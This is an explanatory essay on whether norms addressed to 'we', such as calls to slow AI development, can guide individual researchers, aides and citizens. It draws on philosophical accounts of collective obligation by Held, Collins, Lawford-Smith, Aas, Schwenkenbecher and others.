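# Whether norms addressed to "we" can guide individual action on AI

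## What is the objection to saying "we should" about AI?

People who write about artificial intelligence often say that "we" should do something, such as slow down or regulate the largest models. A statement of what someone ought to do is a *norm*. Norms addressed to "we" raise the question of whether a duty can fall on a large number of people who have no way of deciding anything together and, if it can, what any one of them has to do about it. Moral philosophers have mostly studied this question through climate change and global poverty. In the case of AI, a few companies and governments make most of the decisions that set the pace of the technology, while a far larger public reads about what "we" should do.

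In August 2026 James Betker, who announced in October 2022 that he had joined OpenAI, published a short post called *We Should Slow Down* on his personal blog, Non_Interactive. He expected enormous technological progress in a very short time and feared that it would strain already fragile social institutions. "We should pull back on the throttle a bit", he wrote, to allow time to adapt.

Suppose three people read the post and agree with all of it. One is a researcher at a leading AI company who has some say over her own projects but none over release dates. Another is an aide who writes briefings and drafts amendments for a legislator, who casts the votes. The third is a citizen who doesn't work in AI but votes and sometimes uses a chatbot. What should each of them do?

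The researcher could work more slowly, though a colleague might do the work she leaves undone. She could also argue for a slower schedule inside the company, or resign. The citizen has no AI development to slow down. The aide has a little more to go on, because Betker goes on to argue that competition and debt drive the leading companies and that only government can slow them down. But the aide still does not know what a bill should require. A norm gives *action guidance* when someone who accepts it can work out from it what to do, and by that standard this norm gives these three readers very little.

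Complaints about this use of "we" predate the current wave of AI. In 2017, L. M. Sacasas made one on his blog, The Frailest Thing, in response to a newspaper article that urged readers to decide what type of society they wanted and then start moving towards it. He objected that "we" and "us" in such passages have no meaningful antecedent. He also argued that very few communities exist between the individual and the state in which people could deliberate about a technology and then direct its use. If he is right, replacing "we" with the name of a group would fix the grammar but wouldn't help much, because very few groups could act on the advice.

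One of Sacasas's readers replied in the comments that the word "we" is not empty, since everyone on the planet shares the same predicament. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because "we" can refer to the people a technology affects without referring to anyone who can decide about it.

A better reply is that some communities do decide. The Amish are the model in The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI*. An Amish community weighs a new device, such as roller skates or a combustion engine, against its rule of life before accepting or refusing it. But this process settles only what its own members will use. The community has no say over how fast a company in California trains its next model, which is the kind of thing Betker wants to change.

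A blunter version of the objection, found on internet forums about AI risk, is that communities are not people. When someone asks why "the community" does not put more effort into lobbying, for example, the usual answer is that no individual in it took the job on. When some do, the result looks like a few individuals lobbying. It is more helpful to ask why the average forum member, the organisation that runs the site, or its best-known writers do not lobby. The answers differ, and some of these people already do. The objection seems right about loose communities, but it does not apply to a parliament, which can pass a law although none of its members can pass one alone.

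### Who could "we" be?

"We" conflates two roles. The *addressee* of a norm is whoever the speaker is talking to and wants to take it up. The *bearer* is whoever has the obligation and fails if it goes unmet. They are often the same person, but when a columnist tells her readers that Congress ought to pass a law, the readers are the addressees and Congress is the bearer.

Not everything can bear an obligation. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A woman who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning man, though she may have a duty to shout for help. In *Abilities and Obligations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins adds that the function of obligations is to guide action. On her account, anyone who makes a demand leaves the decision to the recipient, so a demand presupposes a recipient that can decide.

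Companies and states pass this test. They are *group agents*, which are groups with a procedure for making decisions and assigning tasks. An *unorganised group* has no such shared procedure. Collins gives "humanity" and "carbon emitters" as examples and concludes that such groups cannot have obligations, though other philosophers disagree. One can leave that dispute open and still classify the groups that "we" usually refers to in writing about AI.

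| "We" as | Can it decide anything? |
| --- | --- |
| Humanity | No; no procedure covers everyone |
| A country | The state can; its people cannot, outside a vote |
| The AI industry | No, though each company in it can |
| One company | Yes, through its board and managers |
| AI researchers | No, though each researcher can |
| The readers of a piece | No, though each reader can |

The largest "we" in the table appeals to people who otherwise agree on little. An essay in The New Atlantis pairs OpenAI's charter, which declares that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", with a 2023 essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and a leading adversary of the companies, who concluded "Shut it down." The New Atlantis essayist observes that nobody has the legal authority to shut it down, and that putting the problem that way keeps people from considering what they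 and their own community could do. This is a fair criticism of the slogan. The essayist also makes a political objection, that arguments over technology are at bottom struggles over who counts as "we". That objection concerns who may speak for whom, and settling it would not determine what the aide should draft.

### Each of us, or all of us together

Even when everyone agrees on which group "we" refers to, "we should slow AI development" can mean two things. It can mean that each of us should, which makes the sentence shorthand for many norms, one for each member of the group. Or it can mean that we should together, which makes it a single norm that applies to the group as a whole.

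The difference matters when someone tries to act. If each of us should slow down, the researcher can slow her own work, but the citizen has nothing to slow because he takes no part in developing AI. To give him a task, one has to change what the norm is about, such as to writing to his representative or talking to his neighbours. Collins describes the same shift in climate ethics. People who try to turn humanity's responsibility for global warming into guidance for individuals end up talking about a particular holidaymaker who could fly less, or a diplomat who contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. Their claims are then about flying and negotiating rather than halting global warming, which neither the holidaymaker nor the diplomat can do.

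If "we should slow down" instead means that we should do so together, the norm is still about the overall pace of AI, which seems to be what Betker cares about. But none of the three readers controls that pace, and if "we" is an unorganised group, there is no agent to receive the instruction and act on it.

Some people who write "we should" probably mean instead that the world would go better if AI development were slower. This is a claim about outcomes. It assigns no duty to anyone, and it can be true even when nobody can do anything about it. Many "we should" sentences, including Betker's, are easier to defend when read this way. But readers who accept the claim still have to learn what to do from some other source.

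### What a more precise sentence would cure

Critics of "we should" tend to combine four complaints: the speaker doesn't say who should act, the group referred to cannot act, the speaker doesn't divide the task among its members, and the speaker excuses themselves. Better wording deals with some of these problems but does little about others.

The easiest problem to fix is that *nobody is named*. Tran, Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research*, reviewed 65 studies of AI in the teaching of social and emotional skills. They found that 47 drew no policy implications. The other 18 did, half of them in a single recommendation, and such recommendations often lacked guidance for any particular actor. These studies cover a small area of education research, so the findings can't be generalized to all writing about AI. But the remedy Tran and colleagues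 propose would work more widely. They recommend stating who should act, what they should do, why, when and where, and how strong the recommendation is.

Members of the public don't need special training to say who should act on AI. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), lay people proposed measures against the harms of AI and said who should take each one. After merging similar answers, the researchers had 228 pairs of actor and measure that policy could act on. Government was the most common choice, at 27 per cent, followed by technology companies at 26 and news publishers at 21.

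"Technology companies" and "news publishers" name groups, but they invite the complaint that a group like this cannot decide anything. Only individual publishers, for example, can decide whether to let AI write their articles. Guidelines written by professionals have the same weakness. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, these documents rarely define responsibility, and they assign it to very different actors, including developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". A writer can often fix this by replacing "industry" with "each company" or the name of one. This works when a single company or state can take the proposed action alone. No single company or state controls the overall pace of AI development, so rewording a call for a general slowdown in this way mostly shows that nobody is in a position to decide on one.

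*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that is about as precise as public statements on this subject get. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until shared safety standards exist, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. This improves on "we" because he names labs and governments, which can make decisions, and gives a condition for ending the slowdown. The aide could take the part about governments to his employer tomorrow. But Pachocki only *expects and hopes* for slowdowns, and in the passage Sloan quotes he does not say which lab should go first, by how much it should slow down, or who should write the shared standards.

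So even a fairly precise norm can face the complaint that *the task is not divided*. How serious the complaint is depends on what kind of group bears the obligation. A group agent can divide the work for itself. If a legislature resolves to slow AI development, its committees and staff can share out the drafting, and the aide will get some of it. An unorganised group has nobody to do this, so the norm itself would have to assign every task, with one for researchers of a certain kind and another for voters in certain districts. Writing such a norm would require knowing which contributions would help and how they fit together, and few people who write "we should" claim to know that. It would be harsh to blame them, because it is reasonable to seek agreement on a goal before anyone has a plan, as long as everyone understands that the plan is still missing.

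Rewording the claim does not answer the complaint that *the speaker excuses themselves*, and it can make the problem worse. "We" at least includes the speaker, although it commits them to no particular act. "Governments should regulate AI" is more precise and assigns the duty to group agents, but it gives the speaker no duty at all. The speaker can answer the complaint by adding a sentence in the first person singular about what they have done or will do.

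Betker gives an example of something one person can do without waiting for anybody else. He regrets not signing the "pacing the frontier" petition, which circulated while he was on vacation, and says he is "categorically in favor" of it. Declaring support is a small act, but he describes the blog, in Non_Interactive's *What is Non-Interactive?*, as a home for what he writes "off the clock", so it would be unfair to expect a programme from it. The researcher, the aide and the citizen could each declare their support under their own names, though the consequences for their careers would be very different.

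## Can a group that is not organised have an obligation?

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people could be morally responsible. She imagined seven strangers in a subway car. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor, then beats and strangles the victim in full view of the other five. They do nothing, and the victim is dead within five minutes. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more acting together very probably could have, without serious injury to themselves.

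Held thought that the five were jointly obliged to restrain the attacker, and that they share the blame for failing to do so. Her case is stronger because any reasonable person would want the attack to stop, and everyone can see what to do. It hardly matters who pins the attacker's arms and who sits on his legs. Where the right action is less obvious, she thought a random collection of people could still be responsible for failing to turn itself into a group that can decide.

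An obligation like that of the five passengers is a *collective obligation*, which falls on the group itself and not only on each member. The passengers are unorganised, so if Held is right about them, perhaps the "we" in "we should slow down" can have an obligation too.

The argument against this has a simple form:

1. Only something that can act on an obligation can have one.
2. A group can act only if it has a procedure for deciding what to do.
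3. An unorganised group has no such procedure.
4. So an unorganised group cannot have an obligation.

The third step is true by definition, so critics have to reject one of the first two or argue that people can have an obligation together without the group having it.

### What a group needs before it can act

Holly Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, spells out what the second step requires. She starts from conditions that Philip Pettit and David Schweikard proposed in 2006 and weakens them, so that one person can do some of the work on the group's behalf. On her version, a group is an agent only if:

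- somebody sets goals that are meant to be common, and a procedure for assigning roles that serve them;
- at least two people intend the goals, the procedure and its results to count in their own decisions;
- somebody assigns roles to these people by that procedure.

These conditions are not hard to meet. A member can weigh her role in the group, decide that another project matters more, and still satisfy the second condition. Six researchers who share a worry about a project, and let one of them decide who will raise it with which manager, would probably qualify. AI researchers as a whole do not, because nobody sets goals for all of them or assigns them roles.

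Lawford-Smith concludes that telling an unorganised group what it ought to do is "impotent", since the group cannot act. Her objection is partly practical. People facing a problem that they could solve together but not alone want to know what each of them morally ought to do, and being told that humanity ought to solve it does not answer that question.

Unorganised groups do seem to do things, but Lawford-Smith argues that this doesn't show they "can" do them in the relevant sense. She discusses a cattle farm that will close if fewer than 60 per cent of its regular customers place an order this month. By coincidence, some fall ill, some travel and some get their food elsewhere, and the farm closes. The customers put it out of business, so in some sense they could. But a student whose flatmate has locked her in the bathroom can't attend a protest, even though her attending would break no law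 of nature. The customers also closed the farm by chance, and it might have stayed open if bad weather had cancelled a few of their trips.

Held's passengers are harder to dismiss, because strangers who witness an emergency can often be relied on to act together. Lawford-Smith has two answers. The first is that shared norms about helping may already give the passengers common goals and roles, which would make them organised, though in an unusual way. She is more confident in the second, which is that the case doesn't call for a group obligation. Each passenger ought to notice what the others are doing and fit her own actions to theirs. If they all do that, they will probably stop the attacker. She adds that this works only when people share a goal and each knows roughly what to do.

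The second answer seems right about how the passengers should behave, but it gives an odd account of what went wrong. On this view they failed to respond to one another, whereas the terrible thing is that somebody died. Lawford-Smith acknowledges this problem and accepts that we may lament such a death but not call it avoidable, because no agent controlled it. That is a large concession, since two people could have prevented the death by getting out of their seats.

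Lawford-Smith takes the same view of harms that many people cause together. Suppose that over a hundred consecutive days, a hundred people each drop litter into a small lake without knowing about the others, and the pollution finally kills the fish. Each is responsible for littering, but their combined responsibility for that probably amounts to less than responsibility for the loss of the fish. Lawford-Smith argues that the group isn't responsible for the rest, because it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for an action they had no obligation to avoid, and she thinks only the individual litterers could have had that obligation.

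### Why Collins separates ability from obligation

Collins reaches the same conclusion about large unorganised groups, though she accepts much of the opposing case. She thinks such groups can have abilities. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane the flute, they can play a duet together, even if they have never met. A mob with no common plan was able to storm the Capitol.

Collins gives three reasons not to treat these group abilities as lists of individual abilities. First, the outcome depends on how the individual parts fit together. One member of the mob can push forward, but he can't make sure that another pushes at the same time. Second, different combinations of people can produce the same outcome. If one person ran out of money for flights and another took up felling trees, humanity would still be able to make the planet uninhabitable. Third, a group's ability sometimes explains an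 outcome better than a list would. People who buy and sell milk together standardise its price, though none of them sets out to do so.

Collins defines a group as able to produce an outcome if and only if each member can do something that is part of a pattern of behaviour across the group, and that pattern would robustly secure the outcome. The word "robustly" excludes luck. Fifty philosophers at a conference can each aim a dart at the bull's-eye, but they are not able, as a group, to hit it fifty times out of fifty. Ability in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't depend on whether anyone is willing. She thinks its independence from willingness matters politically, because it stops people from claiming that they can't do something when they simply don't want to.

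Obligation is different, she argues, because only something that can make decisions can have an obligation, and unorganised groups cannot make decisions. If every human being decided to help halt climate change, there would be billions of separate decisions, and each person would have the final say over their own. This would be true even if they had persuaded one another on an internet forum. A forum member who says "I'll do whatever the others do" is following many people's separate decisions rather than a decision made by the forum.

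Collins argues that people can make their decisions depend on each other's without making a decision as a group. For example, one driver might resolve to turn left if the car ahead does, while the driver ahead resolves to turn left if the car behind does. On her view, each driver has made a decision, but the pair has not. She says the same about people who exchange such commitments openly, as when one friend says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other agrees. Their exchange causes both walks, but she does not count it as the pair's decision, because something can cause an action without being a decision to perform it.

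Collins claims that obligations require the ability to make decisions. One of her reasons is that obligations exist to guide action. Another is that someone with a good excuse for breaking an obligation usually still owes something, such as an apology or compensation. A creature that can't make decisions owes nothing of the kind, which suggests that it never had the obligation.

Collins's position is harder to attack than the numbered argument. A critic has to show that an unorganised group can act, and also that it can either decide or have an obligation without being able to decide. But her conclusion is limited to large groups and leaves open whether smaller ones can have obligations, so Held's claim about the five passengers could still be true.

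### Replies on behalf of the group

Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), defends collective obligations that would fall on everyone. He accepts that it must be possible to address an obligation to somebody, but denies that the addressee has to be the one who bears it. If the victim in the subway car shouts "Stop him!", five people hear it, and each can decide what to do. On Wringe's view, the five together can bear the obligation even though the demand is addressed to them as individuals, because the obligation requires something of each of them.

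Wringe (2020), in *Global obligations, collective capacities, and ‘ought implies can’*, also argues that one prominent version of the appeal to "ought implies can" goes wrong because it states the principle in a form that doesn't suit unorganised groups. Some descriptions of actions are true of several people together but not of any one of them. For example, a crowd can surround a house, though no member of it can. If that is a legitimate way to talk about what people do, then "can" should also be read as applying to the people together, and it is a mistake to look for a single agent with the ability.

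Collins can accept this last point, since she grants that unorganised groups have abilities, but she could still ask Wringe how such an obligation guides anyone. She imagines God or aliens telling humanity through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change. Any single listener, she says, would think the demand was beyond their powers. She uses the example against a different view, but it is a problem for Wringe's too. Each person who hears the shout in the subway car can see what they are supposed to do, but this is much less clear to the addressees when the bearer of the obligation is the whole of humanity.

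Sean Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, rejects the second step of the numbered argument. He agrees with his opponents that only agents can act, because "agent" just means a thing that can act. But then we can equally well start by asking which groups can act, and conclude that those groups are agents. Requiring a group to pass a separate test for agency first, such as having a decision procedure, would beg the question.

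To show that unorganised groups can act, Aas borrows a case from Collins in which people on a beach can save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. Suppose they talk frantically about how to save the swimmer but don't find a way in time. They seem to have tried to save the swimmer. Aas argues that no single beachgoer tried to do that, because each knew it was impossible alone. Each tried to *help*, and trying to help a friend win a race isn't the same as trying to win it. So the group must have tried. On a common view, being able to do something is roughly being likely to do it if one tries. If the beachgoers would have succeeded by trying, they were able to save the swimmer. They needed no standing organisation, since it can be enough that each of them is ready to act if the others are.

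A group might still have no obligation for ordinary reasons. If the water is full of sharks, perhaps nobody ought to be ready to go in. Too few of the beachgoers may be able to swim, or they may have no common language, so that they couldn't coordinate a rescue however willing they were. If nothing like this applies, Aas sees little reason to deny that the group has the obligation.

Aas calls his argument presumptive, and it does rely heavily on the phrase "they tried". Perhaps each beachgoer was trying to save the swimmer *together with the others*, which a person can sensibly do without believing she could manage it alone. Collins raises the related objection that if the group's trying consists simply in each member's trying, there is little need to mention the group.

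Aas is more persuasive when he criticises his opponents' account of cases where nobody helps. Collins, in the earlier work he criticises, and Lawford-Smith would fault each beachgoer for not taking steps towards forming a group. But if all the beachgoers are lazy, none of them could expect to achieve anything by trying to organise the rest, and it is hard to see why any of them ought to try. Something has still obviously gone wrong, and Aas can say that the beachgoers together failed to save the swimmer.

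### An obligation without a group to hold it

Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations* (2020), avoids the argument in another way. On her view, several individuals can hold one obligation jointly, much as two people can play a duet without there being a third musician. She doesn't claim that an unorganised group is an agent or that it has obligations.

Schwenkenbecher's main example is a real rescue in which passers-by lifted a burning car far enough to free a motorcyclist trapped under it. None of them could have done this alone, so freeing him can't have been any one person's obligation. It seems too weak to say that each was only obliged to contribute, because then nobody had an obligation to free him. Schwenkenbecher says that they all had that obligation jointly.

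A less dramatic example shows why she thinks joint obligations don't reduce to individual ones. Three people are available to lift a heavy table. It takes two, and a third would get in the way. So it can't be true that each of the three ought to lift, and there is no basis for picking one pair over another. But the three can have a joint obligation to ensure that two of them lift the table while the other keeps clear. They can then work out who does what, perhaps with no more than a glance.

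According to Schwenkenbecher, people have a joint obligation only if each of them has reason to think that something they can only do together is morally best, and can work out their own part from there. They must also be capable of doing it together, and it mustn't burden anyone unduly or conflict with a weightier obligation. Ignorance can therefore prevent a joint obligation from arising. Schwenkenbecher argues that people during the industrial revolution were not jointly able to prevent global warming, since they didn't know that burning fossil fuels would cause it. Reasonable disagreement about the best joint plan can also prevent a joint obligation.

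Schwenkenbecher's views on very large groups have changed. In 2013 she opposed the idea that such groups could have obligations when unorganised, but *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) offers a qualified defence of it. Vaccination is a relatively easy case, because people know what level of coverage protects those who cannot be vaccinated, and each person's contribution is obvious. Her 2020 chapter on climate change is more cautious. She thought the public did not yet know enough about which measures would work to have an all-things-considered obligation to close the gap between the emission cuts that states had promised and those needed.

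Schwenkenbecher and Collins disagree little about groups the size of humanity. Collins allows that joint obligations may be plausible for two people, but says that they guide decisions too poorly in a group that large. She does not object to Schwenkenbecher's view, which she quotes, that citizens' obligations concerning problems like poverty will often be collective "only in a very weak sense", meaning that what we ought to achieve together determines what each of us ought to do.

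### "AI researchers ought to refuse unsafe work"

The disputed claim is that researchers ought to refuse together, so that no company can find the staff to do the work. Nobody in the dispute needs to object to the claim that each researcher ought to refuse regardless of what the others do.

The philosophers above developed their accounts mainly for rescues, poverty and climate change, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. It helps to compare the whole field with a team of six researchers who have just watched their model fail a safety test and whose project would stall if they all refused to continue.

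| Can they have an obligation to refuse together? | All AI researchers | The team of six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawford-Smith | No | Only if roles or shared norms already organise them |
| Collins | No, even if they are able to refuse | Left open |
| Wringe | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle |
| Aas | Only if their being ready would probably lead to a refusal | Probably |
| Schwenkenbecher | Doubtful while they disagree about what is unsafe | Yes, if they agree and the cost is bearable |

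For Lawford-Smith, the field is unlike Held's subway car, because researchers disagree about which work is unsafe and have different parts to play. Someone who runs safety tests, for instance, can do different things from someone who manages a training run. The team of six is closer to Held's passengers, because they have all seen the same result and what to do is fairly obvious.

Each researcher can decline a project, and if enough of them did so, the work would stop, provided that companies couldn't recruit replacements from outside the field. So if the work went ahead, researchers could not truthfully claim that they had been unable to prevent it. On Collins's account, however, it would not follow that the field had broken an obligation, because the field could not have decided, as a group, to refuse.

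Wringe's view makes it easiest for the field to have the obligation, but it may require too much of the field's members. Aas quotes Wringe's principle that a member has some obligation to do her part in *any* combination of actions that would fulfil the group's obligation, though other considerations may outweigh it. A researcher would then have some obligation to refuse even if she knew that nobody else would. Aas doesn't see why anyone should have even a weak obligation to do something fruitless. The principle seems more plausible here than for the human chain, because a lone swimmer accomplishes nothing, while a researcher who refuses alone at least takes no part in the unsafe work.

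On Aas's account, the hard question is whether researchers who were ready to refuse would actually do so. They might not if people at rival companies couldn't find out who else was ready. But their present lack of organisation doesn't settle the matter, because Aas asks whether a group could become organised enough to act in the case at hand. Schwenkenbecher's account suggests that shared information could also change the verdict. She says public information campaigns can make people jointly able to do something by telling them the common goal and what each can contribute. A widely accepted definition of unsafe work might do this for researchers.

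So not all defenders of collective obligations would endorse the sentence as it stands. Whether Aas and Schwenkenbecher would endorse it depends on facts about researchers, such as whether they agree on what is unsafe and can find out who else would refuse.

### What turns on this for one researcher

If Wringe persuades the researcher at the leading AI company that her field has an obligation to refuse unsafe work, she still has to find out what that obligation requires of her. Aas acknowledges that establishing a collective obligation won't tell us who should be ready to do what, although it does give each person a reason to look for ways to work with others.

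If Lawford-Smith persuades her instead, she will believe that the field has no obligation, but she still won't be free to ignore the problem, because she may have duties of her own to respond to what other researchers do and to help turn them into a group that can act. Lawford-Smith says that she and Wringe agree on the outcome, because he also thinks that individuals must coordinate. But Wringe argues in *Collective Obligations* that collective obligations can give rise to individual ones and explain them, while Lawford-Smith derives the individual duties from the good that an organised group could do.

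The choice between Held's view and Lawford-Smith's matters more if the unsafe work goes ahead and people are hurt. On Held's view, we could blame the researchers together for not stopping it, provided it was clear enough what they should do. On Lawford-Smith's view, we could blame each researcher only for her own failures, such as not telling colleagues that she was willing to refuse. But neither view settles what a researcher should do today if she is deciding whether to turn down a project and the others might not join her.

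## When does "we ought" settle what each member ought to do?

Sometimes "we ought" settles what each member ought to do. If a shop's customers ought not to complain about a new rule, then each customer ought not to complain. In other cases, people can agree that they ought to do something together, and one of them can still be right to do nothing. Lawford-Smith explains the difference by how the result depends on what each person does.

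She starts with a lecture in which the environmental writer George Monbiot told his audience that only mobilisation works and that we can't be bothered to do it. If he meant that everyone who can take part ought to, he was probably wrong. A smaller number might be enough, a larger number might get in one another's way, and a handful acting without support might achieve nothing.

### Four ways a result can depend on people

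In Lawford-Smith's first example, a supermarket will ban plastic bags only if no customer complains. "The customers should not complain" therefore means that each of them should not complain.

Her second example is a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Suppose it asks the global community to raise enough money to buy a mosquito net for everyone who needs one. Many combinations of donors could raise the full sum, including some in which a particular person gives nothing. But each donation buys more nets and prevents some malaria even if the full sum is never raised. So "we should raise the money" also implies that each person should give.

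Lawford-Smith thinks that "we ought" translates directly into "each of us ought" only in these two kinds of case, at least if people's reason to act is the difference they make. She notes that someone who rejects that assumption could add a third kind, and might say that every left-leaning Scot should vote Green even if the election is already won or lost. A researcher reasons similarly if she refuses unsafe work because she thinks it wrong to take part, whatever her refusal achieves.

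Lawford-Smith describes the remaining two types only in general terms. In a *threshold case*, the good result comes only once enough people contribute. The second type also has a threshold, but contributions beyond a certain point do harm.

To compare all four, imagine an AI company with 1,000 employees. The company is a group agent, but its staff are not, because they have no union. Outside audits of the company's safety testing would do a lot of good, and an employee would lose little by asking for them. It seems right to say that the staff ought to demand audits, but what each employee ought to do depends on how the company would respond.

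| Type of case | What it takes to get audits | What one employee ought to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone must act | All 1,000 sign the demand | Sign, unless she knows that someone has refused |
| Every contribution helps | Each signature buys one more hour of auditing | Sign, whatever the others do |
| Enough must act | At least 600 sign | Sign if enough others will |
| Too many do harm | At least 600 stop work, but 100 must stay to monitor the company's models | Stop or stay, depending on who else does which |

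The second row is the simplest because an employee's signature secures an hour of auditing even if nobody else signs. In the third row, her signature achieves nothing if only 50 people are willing to sign, and if 700 have already signed, the company will give way without it. She therefore needs to know roughly how many others will sign, leaving aside the chance that her signature decides the outcome.

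The last row needs an act other than signing, because it is hard to see how too many signatures could do harm. If all 1,000 employees followed an instruction to stop work, nobody would notice a model misbehaving, but if they all followed an instruction to stay, they wouldn't get their audits. "We ought to stop work until the company agrees" may be true of the staff as a whole, but an employee can't work out from it whether to stop work.

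Another of Lawford-Smith's examples complicates the first row. You and two friends come across a broken-down car that will move only if all three of you push. Your friends dislike the driver and make it clear that they won't help. It would be good if the three of you pushed the car, and if the other two were pushing, you should push too. But it doesn't follow that you should push uselessly on your own. You have a *conditional obligation* to push if the others do or signal that they are willing to.

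The car needs all three pushers, just as the bag ban needs every customer, yet the ban yields "each ought" and the car only "each ought if the others do". The difference seems to be what you know about the other people. You know that your friends have refused to push. In the supermarket, nobody has complained yet, and keeping quiet is easy enough that each customer can expect the rest to do it. If one customer had already complained, the ban would be lost and the others' silence would achieve nothing. So Lawford-Smith's first type also seems to depend on a condition, though one that people can often take for granted. This is why the employee in the first row may stop bothering once she knows that a colleague has refused for good. Only the second type gives each person the same reason to act whatever the others do.

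People who agree on a goal can disagree about which type a real case belongs to, because that is a question of fact. Lawford-Smith says donations after a natural disaster sometimes stop helping, because the difficulty is getting supplies past blocked roads or corrupt officials. Calls for action on AI vary in the same way. If each researcher who reports a flaw in a model makes that model a little safer, then "we should report flaws" is an instruction to every researcher who finds one. "We should slow down" is harder to classify. Someone who thinks each company's restraint gives the world a little more time will treat it like the malaria nets, while someone who thinks rivals would immediately replace any company that slowed down will treat it like the car.

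### When everyone waits for everyone else

Conditional obligations can leave nobody at fault when a group fails to act. Suppose each of the 1,000 employees ought to sign only if enough others will, and nobody signs. The condition never holds, so nobody has failed to do anything she ought to have done. Each employee can excuse herself by pointing to the other 999, even though together they could have secured the audits.

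Aas takes this objection from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who worried that badly motivated people could let each other "off the hook". Aas illustrates it with a towing company whose staff care so little about their jobs that none of them checks whether the others would work. If each has to act only if the others do, none of them has to do anything about the cars they have agreed to tow, which Aas finds ridiculous.

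Lawford-Smith (2012) offers a partial remedy. As Aas reports it, each member of a group with an obligation ought either to do her part or to reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. She must meet one of these two conditions even when the others do nothing. An employee who doesn't do her part and has never considered what her colleagues might do has therefore failed to meet her obligation.

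Aas thinks this remedy is too demanding about people's beliefs and not demanding enough about their motives. He imagines the bodyguard of the Roman emperor Caligula. Only the guards can remove Caligula, by killing him, and no guard can do it alone. Surveillance prevents them from plotting. Each guard thinks the others are decent men who may well join in if he strikes first, so he can't reasonably believe that they *won't* help. On Lawford-Smith's account he would therefore have to strike. That seems too much to ask, since he can't be sure the others will join in and a failed attempt would be terrible for him.

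Loosening the account so that mere doubt about the others is enough of an excuse doesn't work either, as Aas shows by changing the story. Suppose that some of the guards are less decent than they appear and would hang back if an attempt began. A good guard and a bad one could then have the same doubts and both do nothing. But only the good guard would join in if he became confident enough of the others, so only he seems to be excused.

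Aas proposes that each member of a group with an obligation must do her part unless she both reasonably doubts that enough others will act and is prepared to act if she becomes sure enough that they will. How sure she has to be depends on what would happen if she acted and the others didn't follow. An employee who risks an awkward meeting with her manager needs less assurance than a guard who risks execution.

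By this standard, those of the thousand silent employees who would have signed along with the others have an excuse. Those who would have found some other reason not to sign do not, although outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. A person can be prepared to act without being certain to succeed. Aas compares this to a soldier's readiness to fire when ordered. If his gun jams, he was still ready in the sense that matters, because he would have fired if he could.

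But two employees who are each ready to sign if the other does can both wait forever. Aas notes, again following Goodin, that each may also need to be willing to act if the other would act *in response*. If one employee learns that her signature would lead the other to sign, she has no reason to wait.

That makes it important for people to find out about each other, and Aas counts this as part of readiness. His example is the German army's supposed obligation to kill Hitler. Lawford-Smith had argued that the army had no such obligation because it was unable to kill him, since mistrust kept too many officers from signalling that they would join a plot. Aas replies that this depends on what the officers could have done about the mistrust. If part of the trouble was a code of honour that forbade the lies needed to evade the secret police, they could have given up the code, made their willingness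 known, and acted. Someone who ought to be willing to do something ought also to be willing to take the only available means to it, unless the means are too dangerous or wrong in themselves.

For an employee, standing ready might come to something like this:

- deciding in advance what demand she would sign, and roughly how many other names she would want to see first;
- finding out whether colleagues feel the same way, rather than avoiding the subject;
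- telling at least one of them that she would sign;
- dealing with whatever would stop her on the day, such as not knowing what her contract allows or, for a stoppage, having no savings.

An employee who has done none of these things can still say that she would have signed if the others had, but she is harder to believe.

A smaller version of the gap remains. Aas treats signalling and organising as a further joint action, which people ought to be willing to take part in *if others will*. A thousand employees could all be ready to speak up once somebody else does, and all stay silent. Lawford-Smith has a better answer when she considers the objection that the duty to help form a group that can act must also depend on what others do. She replies that one person cannot produce the joint result alone but can signal alone, often just by nodding or adding a name to an online forum. When signalling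 takes so little effort, the silence of others is a poor excuse for not doing it.

She allows for exceptions. A prisoner in a labour camp who would be shot for signalling has no duty to do so. She also admits that the signals may not lead to action. For example, several witnesses to an assault may all be willing to intervene, but none willing to be the one closest to the attacker.

### Who does which part?

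Being ready to do your part is of limited use if you don't know what your part is. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, argues that almost every kind of collective duty raises this problem, because a group does its duty only through what individuals do, and individuals can act directly only on conclusions about what they themselves should do. He doesn't take sides on which groups can have such duties.

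We can't work out what one member of a group ought to do by assigning the group's duty to that member. Humanity may have a duty to limit global warming to two degrees, but it doesn't follow that you do. Schulz compares this inference to concluding that four has infinitely many members because it belongs to the set of even numbers, which has infinitely many.

The missing step is what Schulz calls a *distributive scheme*, a rule for dividing the group's task among its members. He introduces the idea with a birthday cake that ten guests together have a claim to. Most people conclude that each guest should get a tenth, which assumes that everyone should have an equal share. One could instead give bigger slices to the hungrier guests, or hold a lottery. Similarly, if a student society ought to hold a protest, that duty doesn't determine who gets permission, who publicises the protest and who paints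 the banner.

Schulz grants that a duty would need no such rule if only one pattern of contributions were possible and all the contributions were exactly alike, though he thinks such cases are far-fetched. The plastic-bag ban and the demand that all 1,000 employees sign come close, which helps explain why "we ought" seems so informative there. Even the malaria nets need a scheme for some purposes, because people can learn from "the more the better" that they should give, but not when they have given enough.

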